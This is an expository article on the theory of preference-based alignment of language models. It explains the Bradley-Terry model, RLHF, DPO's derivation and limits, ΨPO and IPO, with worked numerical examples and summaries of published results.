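# Preference optimisation and self-play in language model alignment: the theory of learning from contrasts

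## Learning from comparisons between two answers

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which is treated as better. Training raises the model's probability of giving the better answer relative to the other. Developers use these methods late in building a chatbot, when the model can already write fluently, to make its answers more helpful, more truthful or less harmful. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO, 2023), trains the model on such pairs with a single loss. In self-play, a related family of methods, a model improves by competing with its own current or earlier answers, which supply part of its training data.

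DPO and related methods inherit most of their assumptions from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and are much easier to understand if you know how RLHF works.

### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability based on the prompt x and what it has written so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a complete answer y gives π(y|x), the probability that the model produces exactly that answer (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model therefore defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt, which researchers call a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so training can make an answer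 more likely only by making others less likely.

A pretrained model has learned to predict the next token of web pages, not to do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI first addressed this with supervised fine-tuning. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on roughly 13,000 prompts. A demonstration shows the model one good answer, but not which of its other likely answers are bad, or how bad. Comparisons between the model's own answers provide this information.

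### Preference probabilities and the Bradley-Terry model

People disagree about which answer is better. The contractors in the OpenAI project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high. Theorists therefore treat a preference as a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability p(y ≻ y′|x) as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′ as an answer to x. If 80 judges in 100 pick y, the preference probability is 0.8, whether those 80 find y slightly better or much better. The probability also depends on who the judges are. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not to human values in general.

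There are far too many pairs to ask about them all: a thousand possible answers make 499,500 pairs. The usual shortcut is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a single score r(x, y), and that preference probabilities depend only on the difference between two scores:

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have scores of 1 and 0, the formula gives e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, so 73% of judges should prefer the first. Scores of 11 and 10 give the same 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, but no finite gap gives 100%. The score difference is the log of the odds that the first answer wins. According to *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, the Elo rating system used in chess amounts to fitting this model one game at a time.

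The model makes this saving by assuming that preferences fit on a single scale. Under the model, if 73% of judges prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. Real populations may not fit this pattern. Suppose one third of judges rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. An individual's preferences can also be inconsistent. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists preferences that drift during labelling, depend on framing and, for complex choices, can form cycles.

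### How RLHF turns comparisons into a policy

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the roots of RLHF to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning. The standard version for language models starts from a supervised fine-tuned model and then follows three steps.

People first compare answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of this method to language models, labellers picked the best of four answers, partly because reading a prompt takes time and picking from four gives more than one comparison per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

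The developers then train a reward model, usually a language model whose last layer they have replaced so that it outputs a score instead of text. With y_w for the winner of a pair and y_l for the loser, the loss is the average over the dataset of

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, now as something to fit. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, the pair costs 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the pair costs 2.13, and training pushes the scores apart in the right direction. When the true preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, Azar and colleagues point out, the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as the dataset grows. In practice the fit is rough. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested picked the preferred answer 72.4% of the time for labellers whose judgements they had trained on, and 69.6% for other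 labellers. (Given how often the labellers disagreed among themselves, nobody should expect a figure near 100%.)

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to score higher. It doesn't chase the score alone. The objective, to be made as large as possible, is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

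Here E[r(x, y)] is the average score of answers that the policy writes, and π_ref is the reference policy, normally the supervised fine-tuned model that this stage started from. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For one prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers drawn from π. The regularisation strength τ sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy.

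Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and a new policy gives the first one 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. (Unlike an ordinary distance, it changes if the two policies are swapped, to 0.51.) If the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, the shift raises the average score by 0.4. At τ = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.04, so the shift is clearly worth making. At τ = 1 the penalty is about 0.37, which cancels nearly all of the gain, and at τ = 2 it is about 0.74, so the shift does more harm than good.

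Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation. The reward model only approximates what people like, so a policy that optimises against it hard enough will find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. With the penalty, their procedure worked well for its time. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 175-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3.

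Azar and colleagues identify two approximations in this pipeline. The first replaces pairwise preferences with scores, which fails for populations like the three-way split above. The second assumes that a reward model fitted to one collection of answers also gives sensible scores to the answers the policy writes later. Training changes what the policy writes, so those later answers can be quite different. In the OpenAI project, most of the compared answers came from supervised models, and only some came from policies already trained with PPO. Collecting new comparisons on the current policy's answers and refitting the reward model reduces this mismatch. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes such a loop, but each round requires more work from the labellers. DPO skips the reward model, so according to Azar and colleagues it avoids the second approximation but still relies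 heavily on the first.

### Who wrote the answers, and who picked the winner

A loss on pairs needs only a prompt, two answers and an order, and it works the same way whoever wrote the answers and whatever decided the order. The phrase "human feedback" suggests one particular case, in which a model wrote both answers and a person chose between them. Who wrote the answers and what decided their order are separate facts about a pair, and treating them as one causes much confusion.

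SPIN takes the winner from an existing collection of good answers and the loser from the model in training, and assumes that the first is better without comparing them. Delta Learning, a recipe from 2025, also works without a judge. In Lambert's example in *Lecture 6*, the preferred answer comes from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. The larger model usually writes the better answer, though surely not every time. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 used pairs of this sort.

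| Kind of pair | Who wrote the answers | What settles the order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdict on model answers | One or more models | A person's choice | InstructGPT |
| AI verdict on model answers | One or more models | Another model's choice or rating, or the same model's | UltraFeedback |
| Supplied answer against the model's own | A person or another model wrote the winner, the model in training the loser | The assumption that the supplied answer is better | SPIN |
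| Order by construction | Two sources of unequal quality | The way the developers made the pair | Delta Learning |

These categories overlap somewhat. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labellers compared summaries from the current policy, the initial policy and other sources, including the dataset's reference summaries. Some of their pairs therefore matched a model's summary with a supplied one, but a human still judged which was better.

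A pair of answers is a self-generated contrast if the model in training, or an earlier version of it, wrote at least one of them. It is a human-labelled contrast if a person chose the winner. Many of the pairs behind InstructGPT were both, because the labellers were ranking answers from earlier stages of the same model. An experiment that compares "self-generated data" with "human data" may therefore be changing the author, the judge or both, and its result means little unless we know which. Researchers also call answers on-policy if they come from the model currently in training and off-policy if they come from anywhere else. They write μ for the sampling distribution, from which the compared answers are drawn.

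Much of what research papers call human preference data consists of verdicts from a strong model, the second kind in the table. Liu and colleagues, for example, introduce DPO as a method that optimises models "using human preferences", which was the original idea. But Lambert says that most modern DPO training uses a strong model's verdicts, and credits one dataset with starting the practice.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to weak open models so that the answers would differ in quality. GPT-4 then rated each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers to an instruction together and wrote a reason for each rating. In each pair, the answer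 with the higher average rating is labelled as preferred, with no person choosing between them.

The pairs here come from GPT-4's ratings, not from direct choices between two answers, so the preferences among the four answers to an instruction can't form a cycle. Data of this kind will make a single scale of quality look like a safe assumption, but only because the pairs were derived from ratings already on such a scale.

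Cui and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4's verdicts match human ones. They gave 400 pairs of answers, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from the test sets of three other collections, to three student annotators, who could also declare a tie. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 33%. The annotators agreed with each other only 55% to 58% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4 could stand in for one annotator about as well as another annotator could. On coding, mathematics and logic, however, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the annotators and gave more losses to the models that the team had trained. When an expert worked out the correct answers, the results were close to the human verdicts.

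Cost explains much of the shift from human to AI labels. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human preference costs between $1 and $10 or more, and one AI verdict less than a cent. He also cites a rule of thumb that human verdicts are noisy but not very biased, while AI verdicts are consistent but biased. If that is right, collecting more data averages out the noise in human verdicts but does not reduce the bias in AI verdicts. The leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, so AI labels dominate mainly in published research. For example, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) studies how to gather preference data efficiently, and uses a large language model instead of human annotators to keep its experiments scalable and reproducible.

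The same study shows why a theory of these methods has to cover the pairs as well as the loss. The researchers trained one base model with DPO on several datasets, each with a different method of selecting the two answers to compare. Random pairs raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 0.046, from 0.506. Pairs selected by DeltaQwen, a rule named after the Delta Learning recipe, raised it by 0.137. But when the researchers trained reward models on the same datasets, random pairs gave the larger gain on a reward-model benchmark, 0.278 against 0.100 for DeltaQwen pairs. A useful theory would explain results like these. It would start from the distribution over answers that a policy converges to with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and work out how that distribution depends on the loss, the reference policy, τ, the answers in the pairs, and whoever or whatever ranked them.

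## From a reward objective to a loss on pairs of answers

The reinforcement learning step of RLHF needs fresh answers from the policy throughout training, and developers have to tune several settings to keep it stable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) start from the fact that this step has an exact solution that can be written as a formula. No one can compute that solution for a language model, but its form lets developers replace both the reward model and the reinforcement learning with a single loss.

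### The best policy for a given reward

For any prompt, the policy that maximises RLHF's KL-penalised objective J(π) is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

To get it, take the reference policy, multiply each answer's probability by exp(r/τ), and divide by Z(x), the total of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one again. The proof, which Azar and colleagues spell out in an appendix, consists of rewriting the objective as

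J(π) = τ log Z(x) − τ KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at π = π\*.

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, and the answers score 1 and 0. The best policy gives the first answer 62% of the time at τ = 2, 73% at τ = 1 and 99.995% at τ = 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 73% is also the share of judges who prefer the first answer. When the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the best policy at τ = 1 gives them in the same proportions as judges choose them, and at a smaller τ it gives the majority's choice more often than judges choose it.

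Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every answer the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of exactly 100 tokens. RLHF therefore approaches π\* by trial and error.

### From the solution to the loss

Taking logs of the formula and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = τ log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + τ log Z(x)

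Z(x) is still there, but it depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt removes it:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = τ h(y_w, y_l)

where h(y_w, y_l) = log(π\*(y_w|x) / π\*(y_l|x)) − log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

The quantity h is the log-ratio margin: the log of the policy's odds between the two answers, minus the log of the reference policy's odds between them. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, so it now predicts that a judge prefers y_w with probability σ(τh). DPO puts the policy in training in place of the unknown π\* and minimises the average over the dataset of

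−log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l))

This is the reward model's loss from RLHF, with τ log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues call that expression the implicit reward. An answer has a high implicit reward if the policy is much more likely to give it than the reference policy is, even if the policy still rarely gives it. Computing the loss takes only the probabilities of two known answers under the policy and the reference policy, so training doesn't require generating new answers.

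Dropping Z(x) loses nothing that comparisons could reveal. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, pairwise labels identify rewards only up to a shift that depends on the prompt. Such a shift doesn't affect the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among all rewards that differ only by such shifts, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward. DPO can therefore represent every reward that comparisons could distinguish, at least if the policy can be any distribution.

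### What one pair does to the model

Suppose that τ = 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) is +0.5 for the winner of a pair and −0.5 for the loser. The policy now gives the winner about 1.65 times as often as the reference policy does, and the loser about 0.61 times as often. The margin h is 1, so the scaled margin τh is 0.1. The predicted preference probability is σ(0.1) = 0.525, and the loss is −log 0.525 = 0.644.

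The gradient of the loss determines the next update. For one pair it is

−τ σ(−τh) × (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))

The bracket is the direction that raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's. The gradient weight σ(−τh) is the probability that the implicit reward still assigns to the wrong order, here σ(−0.1) = 0.475. Pairs that the policy already orders confidently have little influence, and pairs that it orders wrongly have the most. (Only the difference between the two answers counts, so the loss can fall even while the winner becomes less likely.)

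Before training, when the policy and the reference policy are the same, h is 0, the loss is 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. The policy in the example has nearly tripled its odds in favour of the winner, but the loss has barely fallen. At τ = 0.1, minimising the loss requires far larger changes. If 80% of judges prefer the winner, the average loss is lowest where σ(τh) = 0.8, which gives a margin of about 13.9 and odds about a million times the reference policy's. Small changes to each token can produce this increase because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the whole change fell on a winner of 200 tokens, each token would need to become about 7% more likely on average.

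### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as RLHF even when preferences do not follow that model, provided that some finite set of rewards minimises the reward model's loss.

Their argument pairs each reward with its optimal policy. By the algebra above, the reward model's loss for a reward equals the DPO loss for that policy. Every policy that gives nonzero probability to exactly the same answers as the reference policy is optimal for some reward. If the optimal policy for the best-fitting reward did not minimise the DPO loss, a policy with a lower DPO loss would be optimal for some other reward. That reward would then have a lower loss than the best-fitting one, which is a contradiction.

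The result guarantees that RLHF and DPO agree, but both can still fail. In the earlier example, two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged, as though the judges had no preferences. The loss stays at 0.693, while a predictor that didn't have to give each answer a score could reach 0.637.

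Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this kind of failure by adding up the log-odds of three preferences: A against B, B against C and C against A. Under the Bradley-Terry model the total is always zero. In the cyclic population it is 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The total can also be nonzero when the preferences give a consistent ranking. If 73% of judges prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C and only 73% prefer A to C, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The best scores for that population, with equally common pairs, predict about 66% for the first two comparisons and 80% for the third. Wills and colleagues show that a larger network can remove the error due to limited capacity but does not change this one.

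Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue for a much stricter condition, that the methods are equivalent only if RLHF's optimum gives the preferred answer more often than the other one. This condition can fail. If the reference policy gives the worse answer ten times as often as the better one, the scores differ by 1 and τ = 1, then the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by e and still gives the worse answer 3.7 times as often. But that policy is optimal for DPO as well as for RLHF. The claim that the methods differ here seems to depend on treating each pair's winner as certain, in which case DPO can always lower its loss by widening the margin. When 27% of judges choose the other answer, their labels make too wide a margin increase the loss, and the average loss is lowest at exactly the RLHF solution.

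Yang and colleagues do establish that lowering the DPO loss doesn't guarantee that the model will favour the better answer. Wills and colleagues make the same point about the accuracy measure used in their theorems, the share of pairs for which training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. Both the loss and the accuracy measure track improvement relative to the reference policy, so a model that starts out favouring the worse answer strongly enough can still favour it after perfect training.

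The condition that the minimiser is finite matters more in practice, because if one answer wins every comparison in the data, its best-fitting score is infinite, and DPO then overfits in a way that RLHF often avoids. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, that data are unlimited and that the pairs cover every answer, none of which holds in real training.

### When the policy can't express the solution

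A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what this means for DPO. Among the implicit rewards that the policy can express, DPO finds the one whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, DPO finds it. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

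Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with one adjustable number, θ. The policy gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so each answer starts with probability 1/3. Raising θ favours the first answer, lowering it favours the second, which is the best, and the third answer's probability always lies between the other two. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO raises θ because judges prefer the first.

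With τ = 10, θ settles near 0.1. The probability of the best answer falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, that of the second-best rises to 36.7%, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.97. RLHF with an accurate reward model would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to about 2.02. DPO would also have set θ to about −0.05 if nearly all the comparisons had been between the first two answers. The results differ because DPO weights its errors by how often each pair appears in the data, while RLHF weights rewards by how often the policy gives each answer. This happens without noisy labels or a poor optimiser, and even though the reference policy gives all three answers equally often.

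Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable reward term for each answer in the dataset, and penalises values of these terms that would shift the RLHF solution. The extra terms absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The original model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. When they trained on data from the benchmark itself, the gap was smaller, with DPO at 46.6% and AuxDPO at 52.0%. The gains are large, but they don't prove that misspecification was limiting DPO.

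A policy that is too limited hurts DPO more than RLHF, but a limited reward model does the opposite. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, judging each by its value on the KL-penalised objective with the true reward:

| What the models can express | Result |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Both methods are optimal |
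| The true reward only | RLHF does at least as well as DPO |
| The best policy only | DPO does at least as well as RLHF |
| Neither | Either can win; they tie if the reward model can express exactly the policy's implicit rewards |

A small example explains the second and third rows. Two good answers each have reward 1, and a bad one has reward 0. The policy represents the bad answer as the average of the two good ones, so its log-ratio is always midway between theirs. DPO must fit a tie between the good answers, which makes their log-ratios equal, and the bad answer's log-ratio is then the same. The result is the uniform reference policy, regardless of τ or the size of the reward. RLHF doesn't have to fit the tie when it optimises the policy, so it can favour one good answer heavily over the other, which also makes the bad one rare. At τ = 0.1 this achieves a value of about 0.89, compared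 with 0.67 for the uniform policy.

If the restriction applies to the reward model instead, the reward model fits the same score to all three answers. RLHF therefore stays at the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy reaches the optimum.

Shi and colleagues think the policy is usually harder to represent accurately than the reward. A reward model only has to score complete answers. A policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to capture how good the possible continuations are at each step, which depends on the reference policy as well as the reward. They tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate model as the true reward. RLHF did better when the reward model was accurate and half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO, which collects new pairs from the current policy, did better when the policy was fully trainable and they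 trained only the last layers of the reward model. These models are small by current standards, but Shi and colleagues find the same pattern in earlier, larger experiments. PPO beat DPO when it had a good reward model, and DPO beat PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' original tests, where the reward model was rather weak.

The problem may be hard to analyse in general. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) studies policy learning without assuming the Bradley-Terry formula, but leaves open the case of a limited policy. It also warns that the policy that best fits the preferences may be worse than one that fits them less closely.

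### Too few pairs

Even if both models can express the right answer, they may need different amounts of data to learn it. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, in which the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features. Fitting a sparse reward model gives an estimation error of order (k log d)/n after n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because its implicit reward also depends on what may follow the first token, which involves all d features. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, DPO's error would be roughly 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

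The faster rate requires an estimator that is hard to compute, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. For the practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only that the error falls as 1/√n, and their lower bound for DPO requires n to be at least of order d². At sample sizes that large, the guarantee for the practical estimator is no better than d/n. Their experiments do support the general claim, because an ordinary reward model trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons learned more from small samples than DPO's implicit reward did.

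*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found that the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, in tests on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced much of the gap to how the implicit reward is computed. The implicit reward relies more on superficial features of the tokens, so it does worse on unfamiliar data, even when the two kinds of reward model share the same training data, loss and underlying language model.

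This is a little puzzling, because fitting a reward model to the comparisons can lose information but cannot add any. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) tests several explanations and finds most support for one that applies when judging an answer is easier than writing one. A simple reward model is then easy to learn, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

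Limited data can also have noisy labels, which DPO tends to overfit. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) addresses this by training against the worst case within a range of plausible rewards, but the method can leave a bias that more training data do not remove.

### Answers that nobody compared

More labels on the same pairs would not help with answers that are missing from the data. Azar and colleagues give an example for a related loss, and it carries over to DPO. The reference policy gives three answers equally often, but the dataset compares only the first two. If 73% of judges prefer the first and τ = 1, the loss is lowest whenever the policy gives the first answer e times as often as the second. A policy with probabilities of 49%, 18% and 33% satisfies this. So does one with 7.3%, 2.7% and 90%, which usually gives an answer that no one has judged. Both policies have the same loss, and which one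 training moves towards depends on how changing the probabilities of the first two answers affects that of the third.

RLHF has the same problem, since its reward model's score for the third answer is also a guess. But RLHF applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy generates, including answers outside the dataset. If the reward model scores the first two answers 1 and 0 and the third 0.5, the best policy gives the third answer 31% of the time. To reach 90%, the third score would have to be about 3.5, far above either score that the data support. DPO's penalty acts only through the pairs in the dataset, so it doesn't limit the third answer's probability in this way.

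## The general objective for learning from preferences

Azar and colleagues start from the comparisons, whereas DPO's derivation starts from rewards and introduces comparisons only at the end. Their objective, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), uses preference probabilities instead of rewards. An adjustable function Ψ sets how much each increase in a preference probability is worth. One choice of Ψ makes ΨPO equivalent to RLHF and DPO when the Bradley-Terry model holds. Another gives a method that avoids one of DPO's main weaknesses.

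### An objective without rewards

For a single prompt, which the notation can leave out, ΨPO looks for the policy that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an answer from the policy π, and y′ is a competing answer from the sampling distribution μ. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, so being preferred more often never lowers an answer's score. The penalty is the same as in RLHF.

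The rivals come from μ whatever the policy does, so we can average over them first. Write g(y) for the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over rivals y′ from μ. The objective is then the average of g(y) minus the penalty, which is RLHF's objective with g in place of the reward, and it has the same kind of solution:

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(g(y)/τ) / Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

ΨPO doesn't assume that preferences fit on a single scale, but its solution still gives each answer a single number, g. In the earlier three-way split of judges, each answer beats one rival two thirds of the time and loses to the other just as often. If μ is uniform, g is the same for all three answers under every Ψ, so the best policy is the reference policy. ΨPO therefore doesn't resolve cycles, but it does make explicit how preferences become scores.

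To recover RLHF and DPO, let Ψ be the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds that a judge prefers y to y′ are exactly r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over rivals gives

g(y) = r(y) − (the average of r(y′) under μ)

The second term is the same for every y, so it cancels when Z rescales the probabilities. This leaves the best policy for the reward r, which is RLHF's solution and therefore also DPO's. The proof needs the Bradley-Terry model for only one step, turning log-odds into a difference between scores.

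### When one answer always wins

Log-odds grow without limit as a preference probability approaches 1. Raising the probability from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to Ψ, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. The two changes count about equally in the objective, although the first is a gain of 40 percentage points and the second a gain of 0.9.

When the preference is exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite. Suppose there are only two answers and every judge prefers the first. The gap between their scores is infinite, so the best policy never gives the second answer, whether τ is 0.1 or 1,000. If the reference policy gives the two answers equally often, dropping one adds a penalty of 0.69τ, which is finite and so can't offset the infinite gain.

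Preference data are often unanimous, even if the population of judges rarely is. If 80% of judges prefer the first answer and the developers ask three of them, all three will choose it 51% of the time. If the developers ask only one judge about each pair, every pair looks unanimous.

RLHF should have the same problem in theory, because its reward model minimises the same loss. Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers underfit the reward model. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' rewards is infinite, but regularising the reward model keeps the gap finite, so the KL penalty can keep the policy close to the reference. For example, a gap of 5 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.3%. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, RLHF then gives the losing answer 0.7% of the time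 at τ = 1 and 27% of the time at τ = 5.

This protection comes from how developers train reward models, not from RLHF's objective. A DPO run that stopped when its scaled margin τh reached 5 would give the two answers in the same proportions. Azar and colleagues accept that early stopping can also limit DPO's overfitting, but they prefer to change the objective so that its optimum is already sensible.

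### Identity preference optimisation

The simplest bounded choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The score g(y) is then the average win rate of y, written p(y ≻ μ), which is the average probability that y beats a rival from μ. The resulting method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the policy's average win rate against μ, minus the usual penalty. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two scores differ by at most 1, and the best policy can multiply the reference policy's odds between two answers by at most e^(1/τ). That limit is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

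Developers could pursue this objective with reinforcement learning, using the win rate as the reward, but they would first have to estimate the win rates. Azar and colleagues derive a loss on pairs that avoids both steps. Dividing the solution's probability for y by its probability for y′ and taking logs gives, for every pair,

h(y, y′) = (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ)) / τ

A policy that satisfies all these equations is optimal, so training can minimise the average squared difference between their two sides. This loss has only one minimum as long as μ covers exactly the answers that the reference policy can give.

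The dataset doesn't contain win rates, only a verdict on each pair. Let I be 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y′. The trick is to use the verdict in place of the difference between win rates, and minimise the average of

(h(y, y′) − I/τ)²

This target is generally wrong for any one pair. If 80% of judges prefer y, the average target is 0.8/τ, whereas the correct target is the difference in win rates divided by τ. But the errors cancel over the distribution of pairs. When we expand the square, the target affects the best policy only through the average of h × I. The margin h is a(y) − a(y′), where a(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and each answer is equally likely to come first or second. An answer contributes +a(y) when it comes first and wins, and −a(y) when it comes second and loses. Its total weight is therefore its win rate minus its loss rate, or 2p(y ≻ μ) − 1. Using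 the true difference in win rates gives the same weight, because the average win rate over μ is 1/2. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

Each labelled pair can enter the loss in both orders. With the winner first it contributes (h − 1/τ)², and with the winner second it contributes h². The average of these is (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant, so IPO minimises the average over the dataset of

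(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

At τ = 0.1, IPO's target margin is 5, which means raising the odds in the winner's favour by a factor of about 148. If the margin goes past 5, the gradient changes sign and reduces it. DPO's gradient gets weaker as the margin grows but never changes sign. When judges disagree, IPO's margin settles below the target. If there are only two answers and 80% of judges prefer one of them, the margin settles at 3, the average of 5 and −5 weighted four to one. DPO's margin would settle at 13.9.

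In the unanimous two-answer case, μ picks each answer half the time, and an answer compared with itself counts as a tie. The winner's average win rate is therefore 3/4 and the loser's is 1/4. With an even reference policy, IPO gives the winner with probability σ(1/(2τ)):

| τ | IPO's probability for the winner | DPO's probability for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 100% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
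| 0.1 | 99.3% | 100% |

IPO restores control over how far the policy moves, but it still requires a good choice of τ. At τ = 0.1, IPO's policy is nearly as one-sided as DPO's.

### What happens with very little data

Azar and colleagues tested both losses on toy problems without a language model. In one, a policy over three answers started from a uniform reference policy. The dataset had three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every run ten times. DPO converged to giving only answer a for every τ they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

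The average win rates are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, so at τ = 1 IPO's optimal policy gives answers a, b and c 45%, 32% and 23% of the time. At τ = 0.1, it gives answer a 96% of the time. The three margins can't all equal the target of 1/(2τ), because the margin between a and c must be the sum of the other two. Minimising the loss spreads the error evenly among them.

A larger test used 1,000 answers among which judges were completely indifferent, so the correct policy was the uniform reference policy. With only 1,000 random comparisons in the dataset, roughly 230 answers will win every comparison they appear in by luck, and about as many will lose every one. DPO pushed the unlucky answers to probabilities as low as e^(−57), or about 10^(−25), and raising τ barely helped. IPO came close to the reference policy at large τ but also failed at small τ. With 100 answers and more data, both methods approached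 the correct policy, and IPO needed only a fraction as many comparisons. The test favours IPO because the reference policy is already correct, so any method that stays near it will do well. But it does show that τ controls IPO in a setting where it hardly affects DPO.

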